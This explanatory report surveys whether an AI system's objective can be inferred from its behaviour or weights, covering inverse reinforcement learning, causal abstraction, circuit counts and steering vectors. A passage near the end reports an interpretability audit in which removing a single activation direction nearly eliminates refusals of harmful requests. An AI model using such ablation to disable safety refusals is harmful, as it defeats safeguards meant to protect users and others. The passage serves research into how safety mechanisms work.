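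Noise is also informative when people or systems compare outcomes instead of acting. Suppose someone always ranks a holiday above a dinner and a dinner above nothing. This ranking fits values of 3, 1 and 0, but also 3, 2 and 0. A 50% chance of the holiday is worth 1.5, which is more than the dinner is worth under the first set of values and less under the second. Skalse and colleagues find that, for this reason, perfectly consistent comparisons may not be enough to choose a policy when outcomes are uncertain. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise are enough in a fixed environment, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the values are.

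### Separating the planner from the reward

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, so a planner p and a reward function R produce the policy π = p(R). The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out both p and R from it.

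Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy π there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Three pairs of planner and reward function fit every policy.

| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the observed policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for the others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
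| Anti-greedy | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for the others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Reversing the signs in any sensible explanation also gives one that fits the same policy. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If (p, R) fits the policy, then (−p, −R) fits it too. For example, a chess player who wins nearly every game may want to win and be good at it, or may want to lose and be very bad at it.

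One response is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that because applying p to R gives the policy π, the shortest description of a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. A few lines of code can turn π into any of the three pairs in the table, so these pairs are close to the minimum length.

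A sensible pair probably needs more information, because it has to include a description of the agent's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate the part of each price that reflects desire for the item from the part that reflects the irrelevant number. The policy contains only the total people pay, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Reversing the signs, by contrast, takes only a short instruction, so the sensible pair and its opposite have similar lengths.

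These results differ in strength. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of the first theorem trivial. They prove the results about the three pairs and the reversed signs, assuming a programming language that can express simple operations briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the three pairs, and they support this with evidence from psychology. "Similar length" also allows for a constant difference, which can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, possibly in favour of the wrong explanation.

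Choosing the wrong reward function could have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to someone who wants to help the agent but can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

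All this concerns an observer who has only the policy. The weights may contain evidence about which planner a network actually runs.

### Observing the agent in several environments

If two reward functions would lead an agent to act differently in a new environment, an observer can distinguish them by putting the agent there and watching what it does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish *representational* ambiguity, such as the choice of scale for rewards, from *experimental* ambiguity, which comes from seeing the agent in too few situations. Representational ambiguity is unavoidable but superficial, since doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. They show that choosing the right environments can remove experimental ambiguity, and that in one setting only a small number are needed. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement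 Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh extend the approach to a series of tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

In the earlier example, observing the agent at two discount rates is enough to distinguish R from R′. Let ℓ, r and e be the unknown rewards for going left, going right and ending from s₁. With a standard amount of noise, the log odds of going right rather than left equal the difference in returns, r + γe − ℓ. If the agent goes right 62% of the time when γ = 0.5, this difference is 0.5. If it goes right 40% of the time when γ = 0.2, the difference is −0.4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3e = 0.9, so e = 3 and r − ℓ = −1, which matches R. Under R′, the agent would have gone right 69% of the time at the lower discount rate, so the second observation rules out R′. The observations don't show whether the same amount has been added to both ℓ and r, but this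 would not change the agent's choices because it always collects one of the two.

Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount rates or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided the differences between the environments meet certain conditions. A deadline can have a similar effect in a single environment, because the agent plans for later steps at every step except the last. Comparing its behaviour across steps can separate immediate rewards from later ones, if the reward function stays the same over time and the observer knows the reward for the final state.

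The agent must also have enough control over what happens. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every action leads to a completely random next state. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but the agent can't make it more likely, so it acts as it would if all states were equally good. The paper also shows that, in environments without randomness, the policy of an agent that values varied actions reveals the total reward for each path from the starting state, up to a constant. To recover the reward for each step, the possible paths must also be varied enough. If two steps always occur together, for instance, an observer can learn only their combined reward.

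These methods need an agent that adapts to each environment. If the odds of a gamble change but a trained network's input does not, the network produces the same output and the observer learns nothing new. When the input includes the odds, the network's policy already contains its response to every set of odds. How much the whole policy reveals about the objective therefore depends on which situations the inputs can describe.

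### Assumptions about rationality

Observing an agent in more environments excludes some strange explanations of its behaviour, but it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. For example, an agent that goes right when γ = 0.5 and left when γ = 0.2 can't be greedily maximising one fixed reward for each action in s₀, because the same action would be best at both discount rates. The greedy explanation still works if the reward may also depend on the discount rate. But if a planner-reward pair (p, R) fits the agent's behaviour in every environment, so does (−p, −R). Choosing between them requires an assumption about the planner.

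Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as rational and cannot come from observation alone. One example could be that agents are more likely to achieve what they want than the opposite. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider it promising to start with a flexible model of a roughly rational planner and adjust it to the agent's systematic mistakes.

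The observer's model of the agent need not be exactly right, but some errors matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate find that if the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong only about the amount of noise, the inferred rewards are all off by the same factor, so they still rank policies correctly. No other error is guaranteed to preserve this ranking. If the observer needs only the best policy, the Boltzmann model also works for other kinds of agent, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any error about how the agent behaves.

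Mistakes about the discount rate are particularly harmful. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.2 and goes left in s₀, and the observer knows that ℓ = 1 and r = 0 but wrongly believes that γ = 0.5. The observer concludes that 0.5e can't exceed 1, so e is at most 2. In fact e is 3, and the agent went left because it discounts the future heavily. If the observer then plans for someone whose discount rate really is 0.5, the observer will choose left, although right is better. This error is hard to avoid when observing people, because they do not seem to discount the future at a constant rate.

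### Recovering beliefs instead of goals

An observer who knows an agent's objective can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. A thermostat is not such an agent, because it will make a cold room colder if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. An agent that coped with many such changes would need to track what causes what.

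In the theorem, an experimenter makes many interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or hiding an observation from the agent, tells the agent about each one, and records the agent's decision. The agent's *regret* is how far its decision falls short of the best possible one. If the regret is always zero, then except in rare coincidences, the decisions determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the regret is small, the decisions determine the structure and probabilities approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

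The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients, while treatment B cures patients with a certain gene with unknown probability q and cures no one else. The experimenter gives the agent patients who have the gene with probability α, and gradually raises α. If the agent chooses treatments to cure as many patients as possible and switches from A to B at α = 0.75, the two treatments must have equal expected cure rates at that point. So 0.75q = 0.6, and q = 0.8. Repeating this for other variables builds up a causal model one probability at a time.

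This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment. A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of such goals, an algorithm can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. For goals made of n consecutive sub-goals, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

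Neither theorem conflicts with the earlier example of the medical AI whose past decisions fitted two different internal models. That AI's observer had seen it in only one environment, while Richens and Everitt's observer sees how the agent responds to a family of changes to its environment. Levine also points out that the first theorem concerns the model that the agent's decisions imply. The theorem does not show whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

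Both theorems assume that the observer knows the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that the agent understands its environment and only its reward function is unknown. Levine notes that one cannot recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. In the treatment example, suppose the agent values a cure by treatment B at v times a cure by treatment A, perhaps because B has fewer side effects. The switch at α = 0.75 then implies that 0.75qv = 0.6, which fixes only the product qv = 0.8. The agent may believe that B works in 80% of patients with the gene and value all cures equally, or believe that B works in 40% and value its cures twice as much. Trying more values of α would not help, because every choice between A and B depends on the same product. An experimenter who could tell the agent the true value of q, and be sure that the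 agent believed it, could calculate v from the next switch.

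## Inferring an algorithm and an objective from the weights

An analyst who has a network's exact weights can run the network on any input, change an activation partway through, and see how the output changes. The other weight settings in the fibre don't matter, because the analyst knows which one the network has. But the weights specify only a long series of multiplications, additions and activation functions. The analyst still has to decide which of these operations make up one step of an algorithm, and whether any step deserves a name such as "goal".

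### Black boxes, white boxes and labels

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation. With *white-box* access, the observer can also see the agent's algorithm, meaning its internal parts and which feed into which. *Structured white-box* access adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". White-box access without labels is like having a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string. A reader could see which modules call which, but the names wouldn't show whether any of them represented preferences.

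Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the difficulty is in inferring the level above it. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because a programmer can always add an unused calculation. Armstrong thinks a preference for simple algorithms works well for choosing among them but doesn't work for choosing labels.

Suppose observations feed into two modules, and both modules feed into a third that picks the action. We can label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences" in either order without changing the connections. We can also treat both as wires that pass on the observations, and label everything else "action selector". This second labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it needs no boundaries between complicated parts. It is almost the same as the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which produces the observed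 policy whatever the reward.

Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs as observations come in. For people, another assumption could be that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. Such assumptions have to come from outside the algorithm. Armstrong leaves open whether a few of them would be enough, or whether people's beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled for even many examples to separate.

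One reader objected that this scheme assumes preferences are part of the program. The reader suggested that a program might have parameters a, b, c and d, and that its preferences might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers calculate. Another reader replied that preferences are not a special case, because every model is in some onlooker's head, including the decision about where a black box begins and ends. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the agent, but thought they might still be a natural way to divide it up once they were well defined.

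A quantity can be a fact about the weights even if only an outside observer calculates it. The one-unit network a·ReLU(wx) never calculates the product aw as a separate step, but when w is positive, that product determines every output. An objective of this kind would be an attributed one, which the weights could determine even though no component encoded it. The same reader also pointed out that a program can calculate "preferences" and immediately delete them. An intervention can detect this, because changing the preferences before they are deleted doesn't affect what the program does.

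### Labelling a unit by its effect

Suppose a robot scores each option with the network a·tanh(wx), where x measures how much time the option saves, and picks the option with the highest score. Two different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

| | w = 1, a = 2 | w = −1, a = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when x = 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Output when x = 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Output after forcing the activation to 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

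An analyst's label for a hidden unit has to depend on what the unit does to the output. In the network with w = 1, the hidden unit is most active for the options the robot chooses, so an analyst might label its activation "value". By the same rule, the robot with w = −1 would seem to choose whatever it valued least, even though the two networks differ only by the sign symmetry of tanh. The activation multiplied by the outgoing weight is 1.52 in both networks, and raising this product always raises the option's score.

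The analyst also has to trace the effect through to the action, because if the robot took the option with the lowest score, "cost" would be a better label than "value".

Even then, the label depends on an assumption about rationality, as it does for an observer who has only the policy. Someone could insist that the robot's value is −2·tanh(x) and that the robot reliably picks the option it values least. This description fits both every activation and every choice, so white-box access can't refute it either.

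### One gradient step and two objectives

An analyst can know every step of a calculation and still not know what it optimises. Suppose a network receives two examples, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3), and has to predict y for a new x using the rule y = wx. It sets w by taking one gradient descent step from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

One possible objective is to minimise the squared error ½(2 − w)² + ½(3 − 2w)². Its derivative is 5w − 8, which is −8 at w = 0, so the step takes w to 0.8. Another is to maximise Σ y·w·x, which is 2w + 6w = 8w. Its derivative is 8 everywhere, so one step uphill also takes w to 0.8. Further steps would give different values of w for the two objectives.

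| Steps taken | w when minimising squared error | w when maximising Σ y·w·x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Squared error leads w towards 1.6, the best fit to the two examples. The other objective, Σ y·w·x, has no maximum, so w would grow forever, and it passes through 1.6 at the second step only by coincidence. Infinitely many other objectives give the same first step. For any number c, maximising 8w − cw² takes w from 0 to 0.8, because the slope of cw² is zero at w = 0. Setting c = 2.5 gives squared error, apart from its sign and a constant, and c = 0 gives Σ y·w·x.

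If a network performs only one step, an analyst cannot tell which of these objectives it optimises. Both objectives give w = 0.1·Σ xy for any examples, so more data would not help. Inspecting the weights would not help either, because they contain no second step.

The example resembles a well-known account of how transformers learn from examples in their prompts. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) how to choose the weights of a linear attention layer (attention without the softmax) so that it reproduces one step of gradient descent on squared error. With the data above and a new input of 3, the layer multiplies 3 by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by the corresponding y values, which gives 6 and 18. Multiplying their sum by 0.1 gives the prediction, 2.4, which is 0.8·3.

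When w starts at zero, every prediction is zero, so the error y − wx equals y and the calculation never compares a prediction with a correct answer. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same formula, in which one step from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of the products of y and x.

Training can favour this ambiguous calculation. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) analyses a model with one layer of linear attention, trained to minimise the squared error of its prediction for a new input. It proves that the weights minimise this loss if and only if the model's predictions match those of a single gradient step of the right size. The developer's objective is squared error, but the trained model's calculation fits the objective Σ y·w·x equally well. An analyst who named squared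 error as the model's own objective would be relying on its training history.

Von Oswald and colleagues' layer also updates the examples. It subtracts the new w's prediction from each y, so 2 and 3 become 1.2 and 1.4. A second layer that does the same calculation with these remainders adds 0.1·(1·1.2 + 2·1.4) = 0.4, and w becomes 1.2, as it does for squared error. A second layer that used the original y values would add another 0.8, and w would become 1.6. The second layers of these two networks use different values, and the networks make different predictions, so either the weights or the behaviour would be enough to tell them apart.

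### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

The steps of each calculation so far have been clear from the start, but in a trained network somebody has to find them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that people can understand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards select a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network, with two hidden layers of three units each, was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

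One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "A or B". A reading counted as valid if a threshold could separate the activations that stand for 0 from those that stand for 1, and if the gates fitted together from layer to layer. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

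The other strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR calculates "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We can test whether a certain unit stands for "A or B" with an *interchange intervention*, in which we run the network on (1, 0), copy the unit's activation, and insert it into a run on (0, 0). If the unit does stand for "A or B", the output should change from 0 to 1, because "A or B" is now true and "A and B" is still false. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

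Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, which the paper describes in detail, two of the successful formulas are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

The two formulas match the same units. One treats a unit's activation as "not both", and the other treats it as "both", with 0 and 1 exchanged. This is the same ambiguity as the sign of a tanh unit, and it doesn't affect any prediction. Other explanations of that network differ more, since "A or B" could be in either of two units, and two longer formulas also assign a step to the second hidden layer.

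A perfect circuit may also be only part of what the network does. The full network uses all its connections at once, so if two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the accurate description may be that the network contains both. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter standards could require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

When they repeated the experiment with different network sizes, the number of explanations grew quickly.

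| Units per hidden layer | Median number of explanations, circuit first | Median number of explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit-first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the algorithm-first strategy. The counts of explanations are too low, because the researchers included only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network and did not consider gates spread over several units. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject a circuit.

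Training a network to compute more logic gates had the opposite effect. The researchers kept three units per hidden layer and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network that computes more gates has fewer units to spare.

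A language model has far more units than these networks but also does far more, so these trends do not show whether its behaviour has more explanations or fewer, and enumerating them is impossible. Méloux and colleagues also studied a network with a slightly harder task than logic gates, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search, and contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their part of the computation. Any circuit for the first part could be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. The researchers accept that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

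### When every algorithm fits

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that some mapping must take the system's states to the computation's states, so that changes in one match changes in the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this is too easy to satisfy. Their own account requires the match to hold under interventions as well, a condition known as *causal abstraction*. In symbols,

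τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the resulting states. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting states must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

One of their examples is a task with four inputs. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are, and outputs "yes" if the two results match. In a ReLU network for this task, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if x₁ = x₂, and exactly one is positive otherwise. The pair of units therefore represents whether the first two inputs are equal, although neither unit does so alone.

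Deciding how much freedom the translation should have is harder. Geiger and colleagues describe another model of the same task. It calculates whether the first two inputs are equal and, separately, the final answer from all four inputs, then copies that answer to the output. No part of it compares the last two inputs. But the last two are equal exactly when the model's two intermediate results agree, so a reversible change of variables turns it into the algorithm that compares both pairs. In the new variables, setting "the last two are equal" to "yes" means forcing the final answer to match the comparison of the first two. Whether the model implements the algorithm depends on whether we accept this as an intervention on one variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself locate each of the algorithm's variables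 in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how much a completely free translation allows. They let the analyst apply any reversible function to each layer's activations before matching them to an algorithm. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, for all interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs. The assumptions are that

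- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Since different inputs produce different activations, a translation can in effect look up the input and assign whatever values the algorithm would have at that point, so the translation itself does the algorithm's work. After an intervention, it can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, because such activations always exist. If a route-planning network met the assumptions, an analyst allowed to use such translations could find in it a comparison of driving times, a comparison of fuel costs or a search through every possible road, provided that each led to the same routes.

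The experiments confirm that such translations can be found in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and a language model must name the recipient. Using flexible non-linear translations, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models (a family of openly available language models) that had random weights and could not do the task. With linear translations, the match became close only as a model learned the task during training.

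A translation may exist but still be hard to learn. For the task with four inputs, one algorithm begins by copying the first input, and even the flexible translations matched it only about half the time. The learned translation failed when the test sentences about the two people used names that had not appeared in training. A real feature of the model should work for new names too, so testing a translation on new inputs can expose some false matches.

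### Restricting the translation

A natural reply is to allow only simple translations. Many researchers allow only linear maps or rotations because they assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The theorem doesn't apply to such maps, but they can also give misleading results.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a hidden layer contains two numbers, g and s. The value of g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but no later layer uses g. The value of s is −1 for singular subjects, and the model continues with "is" when s is negative and with "are" when it is positive. An analyst describes the layer using the variables u = g and v = s − g. For "the man", u = −1 and v = 0. If the analyst copies u = 1 from "the woman" and leaves v alone, then s = v + u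 = 1, and the model continues with "are". The change of variables makes the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is plural, although the model makes no such connection.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such a map for gender and plural verbs in Pythia-1b.

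Another example is more plausible. A model that adds 27 and 64 might store the fact that 7 + 4 exceeds 9, so that it can carry a one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of one layer where interventions changed the tens digit as if it stored this fact. But when they removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore seems not to rely on them, though other parts may have compensated. Another check is to plot how the output changes across the two dimensions. For a feature that the model uses, the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. In the false cases, the two directions were at right angles.

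The intervention tests are therefore necessary but not sufficient. An analyst who finds a component that seems to encode a goal should also remove it, and should check that the model itself links the inputs that determine the component's value with the outputs the component controls.

### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour. They might obtain one for politeness by subtracting the average activations for rude prompts from those for polite prompts. Even if adding it makes the model more polite, this doesn't prove that the model represents politeness with that vector.

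Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's outputs. For example, if later layers depend only on the sum of two activations, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (2, 0). More generally, let J be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs for a small change in the activations. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model in the same way.

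The proof uses a linear approximation and requires a non-zero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, which may not exist. A language model usually has far more outputs than activations in a layer, so J can have full rank, in which case only v₀ = 0 works. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have almost no effect in practice, but they did not measure how many.

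Their experiments used two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting text by its vocabulary and style. The average differences in score were only 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations in the two models. On other kinds of prompt, such as emails and ethical dilemmas, the differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

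The small differences are hard to interpret because the random perpendicular vectors, used alone, scored between 95.6% and 101.5% as high as the steering vectors. A random direction has no particular connection with politeness, so the score may have been near its maximum whatever the researchers added, as they acknowledge happened in some cases. The argument from J is sound wherever its conditions hold, but these experiments are weak evidence that those conditions hold in large models.

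A claim about a vector's effect, such as "adding this vector makes the model more polite", remains true even if many other vectors have the same effect. But the claim that this vector is the model's representation of politeness needs further evidence, such as evidence that the model's own activations move along the vector when it reads or writes polite text.

### Explanations that differ only on paper

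Finding many explanations would matter less if they all described the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas that use the same units but swap 0 and 1 should count as one interpretation.

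The method can compare two networks before anyone has worked out what either is doing. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, and measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's. If a network's own variants are no closer to it than the other network is, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The method produces a score between 0 and 1.

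Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of naming the recipient of a gift, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Someone still has to identify the relevant circuit in each network, and the method does not reveal what the shared algorithm is.

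In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for differences that are artefacts of the search for circuits. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the beginning of the same sequence, and the model must supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were and automatically extracted 75 circuits.

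In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the search. Two circuits for different groups of words shared on average 37% of the connections found in either, and two circuits for the same group shared 39%. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuits improved performance on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also indicated that the representations were interchangeable.

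A method that never found real differences would produce the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. Each model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. In six models where direct tests had already shown that the rules used different components, the method detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search sampled from a set of interchangeable circuits. This makes finding many circuits weaker evidence of many mechanisms, at least for copying. Their tests would miss very small effects, and they did not look for differences between features inside a component. They also compared circuits rather than labels, so the result doesn't help choose among the hundreds of ways to read a single XOR circuit as logic gates.

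### Certifying one claim at a time

An analyst may not need a unique explanation of a whole network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study when a limited number of experiments can establish one specific claim about a mechanism while keeping the probability of falsely asserting it within a chosen limit α.

Their answer depends on how easily the experiments could distinguish the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. They measure this as D*, the average evidence per experiment with the best mix of experiments. If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, certification is possible and takes at least log(1/α)/D* experiments on average.

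Suppose the claim is that swapping the outputs of two attention heads changes a model's answer in the intended way more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, each trial provides about 0.0167 units of evidence against a rate of 90%. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so certifying the claim takes at least 180 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, the gap is one-fifth as large, but each trial provides only about 0.00057 units and the minimum average rises nearly thirtyfold, to over 5,000 trials.

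This framework also shows what white-box access adds. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same output probabilities for every input at a certain delay. D* is zero for experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials. But incomplete internal access can leave a claim just as undecidable, for instance when an unrecorded unit's properties could differ without affecting the recorded units.

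They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer to a task. To test a set, they intervened on the model by copying the outputs of those heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then checked whether the model preferred the first prompt's answer. Before the main experiment, they wrote down each claim, the sets they would test and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

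Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more computation, because the analyst has to rule out every smaller set. Excluding all single heads took about a thousand interventions, and excluding all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind. They established that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads to recall a country's capital, while related models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters need exactly three. Yet all three models answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

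Informal practice is less reliable. The researchers measured success on 100 prompts and accepted any claim that the average supported. When the true success rate was half a percentage point too low for the claim to be true, they accepted false claims 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted them 16% of the time.

In one audit, He and colleagues examined a safety mechanism in five models that refused most harmful requests. They certified that removing some single direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of such requests. This took 120 to 200 interventions per model. In a separate test on 572 harmful requests, the models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. The claim is that *some* direction has this effect, so it would still be true if many other directions did too.

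These certificates apply only to claims that an experiment can test, and to the kinds of prompts the researchers sampled. Someone also has to propose the right heads or directions. Cryptographic theory sets worst-case limits on what a person can learn from a program's code, even when they have all of it.

To certify an objective in this way, an analyst would have to restate it as a claim about interventions. For example, "the robot represents total time and uses it to choose routes" could become "replacing this activation with its value for a slower route makes the robot reject the route more than 90% of the time". An experiment can establish the second claim, but not that such a component should be called a goal. For the network that takes a single gradient step, no intervention can distinguish squared error from Σ y·w·x.

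## Experiments that look for objectives inside trained networks

To check whether a method can read a network's objective, researchers need to know that objective already, so Rajcic and Søgaard used the training task as the known answer. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to separate points from two bell-shaped clouds, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attributed this to multiple realisability, arguing that a typical goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

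A probe can fail like this even when the weights are enough to identify the objective. Suppose each network computes a·w·x, with one hidden unit and no activation function. Task A requires a positive output for positive x, and task B requires a negative one.

| Weights (a, w) | Output at x = 1 | Task |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | A |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | A |
| (1, −1) | −1 | B |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | B |

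No straight line in the plane of weights separates the A settings from the B settings. If all four are equally common, logistic regression, a standard linear probe, can do no better than assign each task a probability of ½. Yet running the network on x = 1 reveals the task. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the two weights, but in a chain of ten one-unit layers, the task depends on whether the number of negative weights is even. Ten weights have 1,024 possible sign patterns, so a training set of 1,000 networks could not include them all.

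Rajcic and Søgaard do not state the depth or width of their networks, so it is unclear whether symmetries caused their result. They accept that the probes' biases might explain it, but think this unlikely because both kinds of probe failed. Another possibility is that networks trained on the same task computed different functions, since many lines can separate the same two clouds. Even then, the weights and some labelled points from each task are enough to test which task a network was trained on. The clouds were separable and training converged, so a network trained on task A sorts A's training points correctly. If it also sorts B's points correctly, its behaviour fits both tasks, and the ambiguity does not come from different weights computing the same function.

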